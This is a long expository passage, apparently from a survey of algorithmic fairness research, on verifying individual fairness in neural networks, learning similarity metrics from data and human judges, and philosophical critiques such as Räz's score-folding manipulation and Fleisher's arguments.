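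A network that treats every real person fairly can still fail verification because of how it treats impossible people, although including them can't make a certificate false. It is hard to say how often such failures happen, but the programs that testers use to search for unfair pairs provide some evidence.

In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) checked how closely the records that such programs find resemble real data. Their score compares the distribution of each feature and the relationships between pairs of features, with 100% a perfect match. Six earlier programs scored between 41% and 74%. The researchers' own program scored between 80% and 83%, with the help of a neural network trained to generate realistic records. The score describes a whole collection of records, so a high score doesn't rule out individual records that are impossible, such as the researchers' example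 of a loan to a 10-year-old.

The share of randomly generated records that a network treats unfairly is a poor estimate of how many real people it treats unfairly, and it can be too low. In Xiao and colleagues' network for the Adult data, changing race altered the decision for 7.1% of random records and 16.3% of real ones. Changing age altered it for 10.7% of random records and 26.9% of real ones. In the credit data, with age protected, both shares were about 42%. A possible explanation for the gap in the Adult data, which fits a tendency that the researchers mention, is that the boundary between approval and refusal often runs close to most real people's records.

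Changing one attribute can create an unnatural record. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) calls it an open question whether changing only the sensitive attribute is ever enough. Yu and colleagues took 100 cases from the Adult data in which a program had changed only the recorded sex, and they corrected the related features by hand. One record described a Black man who worked 80 hours a week as a cleaner and was listed as a husband. The model predicted an income above $50,000 for him, but below $50,000 once his sex was changed to female. When the researchers also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back above $50,000.

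This was a false alarm. The plain test raised false alarms in 20.4% of harmless cases and missed 27.5% of the cases that looked discriminatory after correction. These rates fit 10 false alarms among 49 harmless cases and 14 misses among 51 discriminatory ones. The sample is small, and the researchers relied on their own judgement about which features to correct.

Other people might have corrected different features. Yu and colleagues also asked 17 students to build a female counterpart for a man in the data, changing up to seven features, so that the model's decision became unfavourable. Nine succeeded, and classmates then gave 12 assessments of the results. In all 12, the classmate accepted the counterpart as a possible person, but in six the classmate said she was not close enough to the original man. The students also disagreed about whether a separated person could still count as a husband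 or wife. Looking for a changed decision may have tempted them to stretch the similarity, but they disagreed even though they were a small group with the same training and the same data.

Excluding impossible people from the proof can also remove the protection. Suppose a verifier excludes women listed as husbands and men listed as wives. Attribute-flip fairness compares a husband only with a woman whose other entries are identical, and the verifier has excluded every such woman. It doesn't compare him with a wife, because "husband" and "wife" are different values of an unprotected feature. A network that approves every husband and refuses every wife could therefore get a certificate. Anyone who excludes these people also has to change the definition of similarity so that "husband" and "wife" count as matching entries.

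### Scores and decisions

The loan score has the same problem near a cut-off as the certified networks did. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.5. It refuses an applicant with an income of 0.5 and a postcode affluence of 0.6, who scores 0.49, and approves one with an income of 0.55 and a postcode affluence of 0.65, who scores 0.535. Yet the two applicants are within 0.05 of each other on both features, and their scores differ by only 0.045, well within the permitted 0.1.

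Dwork and colleagues' original condition limits differences in people's chances. A lender could meet it by holding a lottery that gave the two applicants a 49% and a 53.5% chance of a loan. The cut-off turns these chances into 0% and 100%. Dwork and colleagues show that further processing of the lottery's result preserves their guarantee, but this doesn't apply to a cut-off on the chances themselves.

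The specification could instead require equal decisions for similar people. Income and postcode could then never change a decision in a certified system, as with age in the relaxed attribute-flip definition, so the loan score would fail for every ε above zero. Athavale and colleagues point out that only a network that gives everyone the same answer can meet this requirement. They add a confidence threshold, κ, so that two similar people must get the same decision only if the network's confidence in its decision about one of them is above κ. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses a similar definition.

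If we treat the loan score as the probability of approval, the confidence is the larger of the score and 1 minus the score. When income and postcode can each differ by up to 0.05, the lender passes at a κ of 0.55 but fails at 0.53, because of the applicant whose confidence is 0.535.

A high enough κ can make almost anything pass. Suppose again that only income counts towards similarity, so that similar applicants' scores can differ by up to 0.425. At a κ of 0.95, the lender now gets a certificate. No score can exceed 0.9, so the only confident decisions are refusals of people who score below 0.05. Anyone similar to them scores below 0.475, so they are refused too. The certificate does not protect an applicant with a score of 0.45 whom the lender would have approved in a richer postcode.

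Athavale and colleagues tested a Compas network at very high confidence thresholds, with ethnicity as the protected attribute. Their verifier found a counterexample at a κ of 0.99 within half a minute, and took nearly three hours to prove that there were none at 0.999. The exact thresholds shouldn't carry much weight, because the verifier approximates confidence and the soundness theorem allows an error of at least 0.01, which is more than the difference between them. The proof also doesn't show how many defendants the network classifies with 99.9% confidence, so it could cover most of them or hardly any.

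## Getting a similarity metric from data and from people

Nobody can write down a similarity metric pair by pair. Even the dataset above with the fewest possible records allows 9.2 million of them, which form about 42 trillion pairs. Researchers therefore try to infer the metric from patterns in the data or from people's answers about a limited number of cases.

### Finding directions to ignore

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from groups of comparable people, meaning people who should get similar treatment even though their records differ. Their first method, FACE, assumes that a person's record x has the form

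x = Au + Bv + noise.

Here u stands for the protected attributes and v for the qualities that ought to matter. The matrices A and B describe how each of these affects the recorded features. Comparable people have roughly the same v, so their records differ mainly because of Au. The program looks for the directions in which comparable people differ most, and the metric ignores those directions:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ(I − P)(x − y).

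P picks out the part of the difference that lies along the ignored directions, and I − P keeps the rest. The resulting metric is a Mahalanobis distance that gives the ignored directions a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1.

Suppose equally reliable borrowers from two racial groups typically differ by 0.1 in income and 0.3 in postcode affluence. The metric would then ignore differences in that proportion, so two applicants who differ by these amounts are at distance 0. The lender's formula from the previous section puts their scores 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17 apart, so the lender fails if δ is 0.1.

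This metric discounts some of the difference in income as well as the difference in postcode. Someone who thinks a lender may always consider income will object. The data can show that income and race are correlated, but not whether a lender may use the part of income that is correlated with race. In Mukherjee and colleagues' method, whoever picks the comparable people makes that decision. The metric mentioned earlier, which ignores the combinations of features that best predict a protected attribute, doesn't need comparable people. But it makes the strong moral assumption that every good predictor of race or sex is irrelevant to the decision.

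The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs of people labeled as comparable or not. It looks for the weights that best explain the labels, assuming that two people are more likely to be comparable if the distance between them is small. It can therefore give a direction a low weight instead of ignoring it.

In their experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues produced the comparable pairs by rule instead of asking people. One rule treated baby names as comparable with each other, and another paired people of opposite gender in the same income class. The income rule discounts whatever typically separates men and women who earn similar amounts, which may include their working hours. It also uses recorded incomes without adjustment, but if employers underpay women, a man and a woman with the same income may not be equally qualified.

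Both methods also rely on the premise that people mostly agree about which cases are comparable.

### Asking an arbiter

Ilvento's *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) tries to get the metric from a human "fairness arbiter". The arbiter is fair-minded, has no explicit biases and knows the field well enough to recognise who is similar to whom, but doesn't have to explain why. Ilvento allows two kinds of question. The easy kind is whether person a is more similar to b or to c. The hard kind is how far apart two people are as a number, which few people are used to giving.

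The method works because individual fairness only requires that the metric never overestimate a distance. If the arbiter would put two applicants 0.1 apart and the learned distance is 0.05, the system has to treat them more alike than the arbiter's standard requires, but it still satisfies that standard. Ilvento calls a metric an α-submetric if it never overestimates a distance by more than a small error α.

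One reference person, r, is enough to construct a metric. If the arbiter puts Ann at a distance of 0.3 from r and Ben at 0.5, then Ann and Ben must be at least 0.2 apart. This follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The learned metric uses 0.2 as the distance between them.

The program first sorts everyone by distance from r, using only easy questions. It then asks for the numerical distances of the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than α, it splits the list in half and repeats this check on each half. Otherwise, it gives everyone in that part of the list the same distance. With 1,000 people, the sorting takes about 10,000 easy questions, or 28 hours at ten seconds each. The number of hard questions grows only with the larger of 1/α and the logarithm of the number of people.

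The learned metric is accurate to within α for distances from r, but it may be very inaccurate for other pairs. Two people who are both 0.4 from r could be identical or 0.8 apart. The learned metric puts them at distance 0 either way, so the system has to treat them alike. More reference people help, because the program can take the largest distance they imply for each pair, which still never exceeds the true distance by more than α. If some reference person is within γ of Ann, the learned metric shrinks her distance from anyone else by at most 2γ, apart from the error α. Ilvento shows that choosing reference people at random works well if most people have many others close to them.

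A verifier could use such a metric safely by allowing for the error. Any two people within ε of each other according to the arbiter are within ε + α under the learned metric, so a certificate for ε + α covers every such pair.

However, this covers only people about whom the arbiter has answered questions. To extend the metric to others, Ilvento assumes that a program can learn from examples whether a new person's distance from r is below a given cut-off. Such a program usually misjudges a small share of people, and a proof about every possible person relies on the metric for them too.

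The main results also assume that there is one arbiter or that all arbiters agree, and that their opinions don't change during the questioning and their answers are consistent. A relaxed version allows the arbiter to give slightly wrong numbers and call some comparisons too close to decide, but the resulting metric has larger errors.

*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) raises the more basic problem that people's judgements may not fit any metric. Suppose the arbiter puts Ann 0.1 from r and Ben 0.5 from r, but puts them only 0.2 from each other. These answers break the triangle inequality. Ilvento's construction would put Ann and Ben 0.4 apart, twice the arbiter's figure, so they would lose protection that the arbiter thinks they should have. The paper instead proposes dropping the metric and learning from a person who points out unfair decisions as the system makes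 them.

### What a sample of comparisons can guarantee

In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) make no assumptions about the form of the metric. They imagine a panel of experts who give distances for a random sample of pairs, and point out that no method based on such a sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

Suppose the panel has judged a million pairs, but not Carl and Dana. A metric that puts them at distance 0 fits the panel's answers as well as one that puts them far apart. If a system gives Carl a much higher score than Dana, it is unfair under the first metric but may be fair under the second. The system could be sure of being fair only by giving the same score to both people in every pair the panel hasn't judged, which in practice means giving everybody the same score. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair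 Learning*, found a related problem even when the metric is known. A model can be perfectly fair to everyone in its training data and still be unfair to other people. A weaker guarantee does carry over, covering all but a small share of randomly chosen pairs.

Kim and colleagues offer a guarantee about averages. They start with a large collection of comparison sets, each of which is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of a Black and a white applicant who both have steady jobs. For every set S in the collection, the system must satisfy

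average of |f(x) − f(y)| over S ≤ average of d(x, y) over S + τ,

where τ is a small allowance. They call this metric multifairness.

The guarantee gives some protection to individuals when a set consists mostly of similar people. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, and the average distance in a set and τ are both 0.01. The average difference in scores is then at most 0.02. So at most a tenth of the pairs can differ by more than 0.2, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.02. The other nine tenths have some protection, but we can't tell from the guarantee which pairs those are.

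The choice of comparison sets matters a great deal. In Kim and colleagues' loan example, one racial group has better credit on average than another. If the only comparison set contains all pairs across the two groups, its average distance is large, so a lender could score everyone in the first group above everyone in the second. Unqualified members of the first group would then do better than qualified members of the second. A set limited to qualified members of each group would prevent this.

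The sample needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so the collection can be very large. But each set must make up a reasonable share of the sampled pairs, so people in very small groups may get no protection unless the panel deliberately looks at more pairs that include them.

If a verifier uses a metric learned from a sample of pairs, the uncertainty about the unsampled pairs becomes part of the specification gap, and the proof can't reduce that uncertainty.

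### Judgements about defendants

Several researchers have asked people for judgements of this kind, mostly about defendants in the COMPAS data. Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury, and kept the 20 who passed the attention checks and didn't rush. Each read descriptions of the same 200 defendants, rated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years, and said whether each should get bail.

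On average, the former jurors granted bail to 18.9% of the defendants they themselves rated extremely likely to reoffend, with individual jurors' rates ranging from 0% to 76.5%. For defendants they rated "likely" to reoffend, individual jurors' rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%.

Part of the explanation is probably that people who see the same risk disagree about whether it justifies jail. They may also interpret "extremely likely" differently, with one person taking it to mean 70% and another 95%. The researchers also paid a bonus for every bail decision that matched what the defendant went on to do. A juror who released people they expected to reoffend was therefore giving up money, which suggests either strong convictions or careless answers.

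Wang and colleagues then fitted several metrics to the risk ratings, assuming that people give similar ratings to defendants they consider similar. The learned metrics were clearly better than standard distances at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves. In a separate test on the COMPAS tool's own scores, the best learned metric got 29% to 38% of such comparisons wrong, depending on how different the defendants had to be, while straight-line distance got 31% to 40% wrong. The improvement of 2 to 5 percentage points is about as large as the variation the researchers report. A risk rating is also only an indirect sign of what someone considers fair, since two defendants can be equally risky for very different reasons.

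Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, asked 43 people directly about fairness between pairs of defendants. For each pair, people could answer that the two must get the same outcome, that the first must do at least as well as the second or vice versa, or that there was no constraint. A metric can't express the one-sided answers, because distance is the same in both directions. The researchers trained models to be as accurate as possible while limiting the average violation of the constraints, without fitting a metric or requiring the answers to be consistent.

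They found that people varied greatly in their ideas of fairness and in how far those ideas conflicted with accurate prediction. A small fraction of the constraints caused most of the difficulty in balancing accuracy against fairness. This helps someone who can accept a few exceptions, but a verifier that checks every pair would count each exception as a counterexample.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, tested whether a similarity metric for defendants should include race, sex or age. They chose 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with very similar criminal histories. In one pair, both had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. The researchers told 234 participants that an AI model had classified one person in each pair as low-risk and the other as high-risk, and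 asked whether this was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group.

If the metric is right about who is similar, people should call these opposite labels unfair. But participants who saw only the criminal histories called them fair 54.0% of the time. This rose to 55.9% for those who also saw race, 54.2% for sex and 58.5% for age, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The main surprise is the baseline, and the experiment can't show whether most people thought one extra conviction was an important difference or didn't mind an algorithm treating similar people differently.

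Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should include age and sex but leave out race. They rely heavily on legal arguments and participants' written reasons, because the ratings alone don't distinguish the three features. Some participants wrote that a younger defendant could fairly get a higher risk label because younger people are less mature and have more years left to commit crimes. Others wrote that an older defendant's past convictions should count for less because they might be decades old.

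In the most recent study, *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) also asks how large a difference in scores people will accept, which is the closest anyone has come to asking the public for a value of δ. Ten annotators first judged whether the two defendants in each pair were similar, for 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. The profiles didn't mention race. Agreement was 0.55 and 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If about half the answers were "similar", two annotators agreed on roughly three quarters of the pairs.

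Shah then showed 30 Black and 30 white respondents pairs of defendants that the fitted metrics counted as similar, and asked whether various gaps between the two defendants' risk scores were acceptable. The gap at which a typical respondent was equally likely to say yes or no was 0.039 in the Black panel and 0.063 in the white panel. The data don't establish a real difference between the panels, because the variation within each panel was much larger. A stricter measure is the gap up to which a respondent accepts at least 90% of cases. On that measure, the middle half of the Black panel ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 and the middle half of the white panel from 0.035 to 0.178. Choosing one white respondent's limit over another's could therefore easily change δ by a factor of five.

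An elicited δ also means little unless the scale of the scores stays fixed. In one of Shah's models, 22% of the tested pairs violated the elicited limits. After Shah moved every score nine tenths of the way towards 0.5, no tested pair violated the limits, although every decision at a threshold of 0.5 stayed the same.

### Judgements about online comments

In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) studied filters that detect toxic comments. They generated pairs of comments that differ in the demographic group they mention, for example by replacing a reference to Christians with one to Muslims. They showed each of 720 pairs to nine workers and asked whether a moderator should treat the two comments similarly.

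About 85% of individual answers were yes. After the researchers took a majority vote for each pair, 94% to 97.5% of pairs were labeled yes, depending on how the researchers had generated the pairs. The vote makes the public look more united than it is, because an eight-to-one split and a five-to-four split both become a yes.

Dorner and colleagues also trained a language model to predict people's answers for pairs that nobody had judged. Most of the pairs used for training had only one human label, so the researchers collected two more answers for each of 500 pairs that the worker and the model had both labeled "treat similarly", but for which the model's prediction was uncertain. For 47% of these pairs, both new workers contradicted the first. The pairs were unusually doubtful, so the error rate across all the labels was probably much lower.

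At its best setting, the trained model recognised 87% of the pairs that deserved similar treatment and 47% of those that didn't, an average of 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. As a specification, the model would leave out about one in eight of the pairs that people wanted to protect and require equal treatment for about half the pairs that people thought were different. Some of those differences are subtle. For example, replacing "boys" with "Hindus" in an otherwise harmless remark about fishing trips can make it sound like mockery.

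Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, used the same comments to study who disagrees with whom. After removing pairs whose comments no longer meant the same thing, they chose the 1,500 pairs on which earlier workers had disagreed most. They then recruited 1,000 annotators to judge 20 pairs each.

This choice greatly affects the numbers. Lerner and colleagues measure disagreement as the chance that two answers drawn at random will differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. In the earlier data, the median was 0.198, the value when eight of nine workers agree. In the new data it was 0.558, so two random answers differed more often than not. The higher figure measures disagreement about contentious pairs, not about moderation in general.

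On these pairs, annotators' personal views differed by age, politics and education. Compared with graduates, people whose education ended with high school had 0.79 times the odds of saying that a moderator could treat the two comments differently. If graduates said so in 30% of their answers, the high school group would say so in about 25%. Political independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats, while Republicans did not differ significantly from Democrats. The direction of the age effect is unclear, because the paper's table implies that people aged 38 and over were more likely to want similar treatment, but its text says the opposite. Gender made no difference. Race and LGBTQ+ identity had significant effects only when annotators guessed what the average American would say.

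Selecting contentious pairs probably exaggerates these differences too, since groups can't differ much on pairs that almost everyone agrees on. Even on contentious pairs, a gap of five percentage points is small compared with the disagreement within each group. Recruiting a panel that matches the population is sensible, but its members will still disagree.

### Error, bias and different values

These studies show that people give different answers, and there are at least three possible reasons. People may be inconsistent and would answer differently tomorrow. They may be biased and would reject their answers if they saw what had influenced them. Or they may hold different values and would stand by their answers after careful thought.

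Inconsistency is the easiest problem to deal with. If each judge's answer is the right distance plus a random error, the errors tend to cancel out when the answers are averaged. If each judge is typically off by 0.2, the average of 100 judges is typically off by 0.02.

Fleisher argues that averaging doesn't remove a bias that judges share, however many judges there are. Suppose the right distance between a Black and a white applicant is 0.03, but most judges unconsciously see people of different races as 0.05 further apart than they are. The average then approaches 0.08. If ε is 0.05, the two applicants no longer count as similar and lose their protection. Adding judges only makes this more certain. Ilvento's arbiter has no explicit biases, but Fleisher is worried about biases that people don't know they have.

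Fleisher doesn't conclude that we should stop asking people, since all ethical reasoning relies on human judgement at some point. One reply is to check judgements about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, as moral philosophers do. Another is to combine individual fairness with group criteria. If a biased metric lets a lender reject far more Black applicants, comparing rejection rates may reveal this even though every individual comparison looks fine. Fleisher thinks group criteria are less vulnerable to this sort of bias, though not immune. They can show a gap, but someone still has to judge whether it is unfair. Hiding race from the judges, as Shah did, removes one source of bias, but the judges still see features that act as proxies for race.

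The human studies provide little evidence of how large the shared bias is. Nguyen and colleagues found that showing race had no significant effect, but participants who knew that race shouldn't matter may have tried not to let it affect their answers. Averaging could also hide a bias if the Black defendant had the high-risk label in some pairs and the white defendant in others. A better test would show different people the same pair with the races swapped. Even a clear result would apply only to biases that someone had thought to test for.

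Averaging people's answers makes sense if there is a right distance and the answers are imperfect measurements of it, but people may also disagree because they hold different values. If one person thinks that youth makes a high risk label fair and another thinks it is a reason for leniency, their average may be a position that neither holds. Better questions and more careful judges would help to show how much of the disagreement comes from different values, but wouldn't remove that disagreement. Jung and colleagues could avoid the problem in their experiment by training separate models for different people, but a court that uses one tool for every defendant has to settle on one specification.

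## What similar treatment leaves out

Suppose a court settled on one specification, everybody accepted its metric, and a verifier certified that the court's risk tool never gives two similar defendants scores that are too far apart. Fleisher argues that the tool could still be unfair, because treating similar people similarly isn't enough for fairness.

### Refusing everyone

The simplest counterexample is a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar applicants similarly because it treats all applicants the same, but those who would have done well at college can reasonably complain. In another of Fleisher's cases, a tool for predicting reoffending satisfies the condition, and then its creators raise every defendant's score by the same large amount for no reason. The gaps between scores stay the same, so the tool still satisfies the condition, but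 every defendant now appears more dangerous than the evidence supports.

Zhang and Sun's training method needs a fair network to start from. To prove that one exists, they use a network of the first kind, setting every weight to 0 and every bias (the constant that a neuron adds to its sum) to some number c. The network then ignores its input and gives everyone the score c. It satisfies attribute-flip fairness, and it satisfies the ε-δ specification for every metric, ε and δ, so certifying it doesn't require settling any of the disputes about similarity.

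Refusing people can also be the easiest way to comply. In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025), Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues consider a group of people who are all similar to each other, only one of whom gets a favourable decision. If there are 100 of them, 99 have a complaint. A lender could remove every violation by approving the other 99 or by refusing the one person it had approved. The refusal changes only one decision, but it makes that person worse off and helps nobody. Khedr and Shoukry's Law School network may have moved some way in this direction, since its share of positive predictions fell by more than half as its certified share rose.

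Ben-David and colleagues also give an account of fairness that suggests a reply to Fleisher. In their example, a university rejects a student who later graduates with distinction from a similar university. This may show only that the first university made a mistake. The student has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. On this view, unfairness always involves a comparison with someone else, so a system that rejects everyone makes many mistakes but isn't unfair to anyone.

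Fleisher considers a similar reply and rejects it. On many accounts, fairness requires that a person's treatment be justifiable to them, regardless of how others are treated, and a rejected applicant who called the system unfair would not seem to be misusing the word. The dispute is partly about what "unfair" means, but even if we used it only for comparisons between people, a fair system could still be plainly wrong. Either way, a court that wants to know whether its tool treats defendants acceptably needs more than the certificate.

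### Reordering people without losing the guarantee

A system that refuses everyone is at least easy to spot. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, describes manipulations that are harder to notice. Take a network f that satisfies the Lipschitz condition and apply some function φ to each of its scores. The function is non-expansive if it never moves two scores further apart:

|φ(r) − φ(s)| ≤ |r − s|, for all scores r and s.

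For any two people x and y, it follows that

|φ(f(x)) − φ(f(y))| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

So the altered network also satisfies the condition, whatever the metric. The same argument works for the ε-δ version, with δ in place of d(x, y) for every pair within ε of each other. The old certificate and this line of algebra together prove the specification for the new network, without another run of the verifier.

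Giving everyone the same score and raising every score by the same amount are both non-expansive. So is replacing each score r with 1 − r, which puts the best applicants last. For attribute-flip fairness, φ doesn't have to be non-expansive. If two people always get the same decision, they still do when every approval becomes a refusal and every refusal becomes an approval.

These changes affect everybody, and most of them would ruin the network's accuracy. Räz's folding map is more selective. It reverses the order of scores only between two chosen points, t and t′:

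- φ(r) = r, if r is below t
- φ(r) = 2t − r, if r is between t and t′
- φ(r) = r − 2(t′ − t), if r is above t′.

The graph of φ rises, falls between t and t′, and then rises again. It has no jumps, because the two formulas that meet at t both give t there, and the two that meet at t′ both give 2t − t′.

To prove that φ is non-expansive, take any two scores s < r and cut the stretch between them at t and t′, if those points lie inside it. On each piece, φ is a straight line with a slope of 1 or −1, so it changes by exactly the length of the piece, either up or down. These changes may partly cancel, but they can't add up to more than the whole length, r − s. (Räz proves the same thing by checking six cases.)

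With t = 0.5 and t′ = 0.6, the map has these effects.

| Score before | Score after |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 |

The people with 0.52 and 0.58 now rank in the opposite order. Their scores are still 0.06 apart, so the guarantee still holds for them, as it does for every other pair. The people who had 0.45 and 0.65 are now tied. If the lender approves everyone with at least 0.5, it now refuses everyone whose original score was between 0.5 and 0.7. The result is still an ordinary neural network, because a few extra neurons after the final score can compute φ(r) = r − 2 ReLU(r − t) + 2 ReLU(r − t′).

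Someone could use a fold to hurt a particular group. Suppose that 40% of group A and 10% of group B score between 0.5 and 0.6, averaging 0.55 in each group, and that 20% of each group score above 0.6. The fold lowers scores inside the interval by 0.1 on average and scores above it by 0.2. Group A's average score therefore falls by 0.08 and group B's by 0.05. If the two averages were equal before the fold, group A's is now 0.03 lower.

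This works only if the groups' scores have different distributions, and the manipulator has to accept the harm to everyone else with a high score. Räz also discusses a gentler map, which gives everyone in an interval the same score and closes the resulting gap in the scores. It is harder to detect because nobody moves ahead of anyone else in the ranking, and it could arise innocently when someone rescales the scores.

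One remedy is to also require the scores to be in the right order. Räz recommends this where order matters, but the metric can't supply the right order because distance has no direction. For the same reason, a counterexample to the Lipschitz condition doesn't identify which of the two people the system has treated unfairly. Ben-David and colleagues think any meaningful version of individual fairness should identify that person. In one version they propose, anyone whose features lie between those of approved people should be approved too. This would detect some folds. Suppose the original score is a weighted sum of features and the cut-off is 0.45. After the fold, the lender approves applicants who used to score 0.5 and 0.7 but refuses someone whose features are exactly halfway between theirs.

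Another remedy is to require that dissimilar people get dissimilar treatment. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, considers this requirement at least as compelling as the original, and writes it as the same inequality reversed:

D(Mx, My) ≥ d(x, y).

If both inequalities hold, the difference between two people's scores must equal the distance between them. A constant network then fails, and so does a folded one, because people who used to be 0.2 apart can end up tied. However, a network still passes if every score is raised by the same amount or the entire order is reversed. Many metrics also make the combined requirement impossible to meet. For example, no scores work for three applicants who are each 0.2 from the other two, because two scores that are each 0.2 from a third must be either equal or 0.4 apart.

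Removing all room for manipulation would require a complete list of the right distribution of predictions for every person in a given set. Räz (2022) considers this possibility in an earlier version of the same paper and calls it Leibniz fairness. Such a list would give no guidance about new applicants outside the set.

### Which cases are alike

These manipulations are possible even with a good metric, and people could also agree on a bad one. Fleisher compares two universities. At one, an admissions program has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants to Black applicants with the same record. It is very accurate at picking successful students, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, since the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to test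 preparation. A program trained on its decisions learns to admit more Black applicants.

Each program satisfies the Lipschitz condition under some metric that takes race into account. In the second case, the metric could put a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Fleisher thinks the first program is clearly worse, even for someone who doubts that affirmative action is permissible. But similarity doesn't explain why, so the explanation has to come from a judgement about which uses of race are fair. Attribute-flip fairness doesn't distinguish the two programs either, since both fail it if recorded race affects their decisions.

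Philosophers have long criticized Aristotle's maxim that we should treat like cases alike as empty, because any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, and the maxim gives no way to tell which respects matter. Fleisher traces this point in modern ethics back at least to William Frankena in 1966, and cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer for a version about judges. The parties in court usually disagree about whether two cases raise the same issues, even though everyone may accept that cases raising the same issues deserve the same verdict. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, applies this to protected attributes. Two people from different protected groups count as alike only if we leave those groups out of the comparison, and the maxim provides no reason to do so.

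Räz gives the complaint a mathematical form. Suppose each person's record contains something unique, such as a fingerprint or a full DNA sequence, and the metric puts any two different records at a distance of 1. Two people's chances can never differ by more than 1, so every decision procedure satisfies the Lipschitz condition. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance 0 from each other permits only procedures that give everyone the same chances.

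This result bears on a common argument for individual fairness, that people deserve to be judged as individuals. Binns replies that a trained model gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises about groups, though smaller ones. Judging someone individually would mean being willing to consider facts and reasons that the model can't take into account. Räz disagrees, because no two people share all their features if the records are detailed enough. But if the metric also gives enough weight to whatever makes each person unique, the condition no longer protects anyone.

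The maxim is open to the charge of emptiness until someone chooses a metric. After that, the condition can rule out a great deal. Attribute-flip fairness ruled out at least 19 of Biswas and Rajan's 25 networks. Fleisher calls a similar reply promising, in which the metric records people's judgements about what is fair and the condition is used to find decisions that conflict with them. A verifier helps because nobody could compare trillions of pairs by hand, but the certificate then shows only that the network is consistent with those judgements.

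### Values that cannot be traded off

For some decisions, there may be no accurate metric to agree on. Fleisher describes an admissions committee choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and test score, 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide, and it reasonably remains undecided after Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. If the two had been exactly equal before, the extra 20 points would have decided it in Claire's favor. Philosophers call values incommensurable if they have no common measure, which may be true of community service and intellectual achievement.

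Suppose that a metric gives each applicant's distance from an ideal applicant, Alice, and write Claire⁺ for Claire with her new score. Fleisher derives three requirements:

- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire), because the committee couldn't choose between them
- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire⁺), because it still can't
- d(Alice, Claire⁺) < d(Alice, Claire), because Claire's application has improved.

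The two equations put Claire and Claire⁺ at the same distance from Alice, which contradicts the inequality. So no metric meets all three requirements.

The argument assumes that the committee is unable to choose only when the distances are exactly equal. Assuming instead that it is undecided whenever the distances are within some margin of each other may not explain its choices. The committee might stay undecided even if Claire gained 100 points, yet easily choose between two applicants who differed only by 100 points. The margin would have to be wide enough to leave the committee undecided in the first case but too narrow to do so in the second.

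A better reply is that a similarity metric doesn't have to rank anyone. It could put Bridget and Claire 0.3 apart and Claire and Claire⁺ 0.01 apart without contradiction, so a metric can exist. But a verifier needs a specific number, and someone still has to justify the 0.3, which limits how differently the college may treat Bridget and Claire. If the values have no common measure, it is hard to see what would make 0.3 right and 0.1 wrong.

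Fleisher suggests that a partial ranking of people by similarity might replace the metric, but this would give weaker protection because it wouldn't represent how large the differences are. Attribute-flip fairness avoids the problem because it never compares Bridget with Claire, but that also means it doesn't limit how differently the college treats them.

### Requirements to add

Fleisher and Eva both discuss similar treatment as, at most, a necessary condition for fairness. If it is necessary, a counterexample shows unfairness, while a certificate rules out only one kind of unfairness. Fleisher concludes, more cautiously, that clear violations are evidence of unfairness and that satisfying the condition is some evidence of fairness, which other evidence can outweigh.

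Even the claim that the condition is necessary has exceptions. A minimum driving age treats two people born a day apart very differently. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who point out that strictly treating like cases alike would forbid such cut-offs. Most people accept them, presumably because a clear rule is easy to follow and enforce. So a counterexample may call for an explanation before anyone judges the treatment unfair.

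A minimum accuracy is the natural requirement to add to rule out trivial solutions. On the Adult income data, a minimum of 80% would exclude Zhang and Sun's starting network, which is about 75% accurate, and admit their trained networks, which are about 83% accurate. The German credit data leave less room to set a minimum, because the trained networks reach only about 75% and a constant answer reaches about 70%.

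An accuracy requirement wouldn't stop the university that prefers white applicants, because racism elsewhere makes its program accurate. It can also fail to rule out a fold. If a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 0.3, folding the scores between 0.5 and 0.6 changes neither the decisions nor their accuracy. But if the interest rate depends on the score, the fold makes some people pay more than others who used to rank below them.

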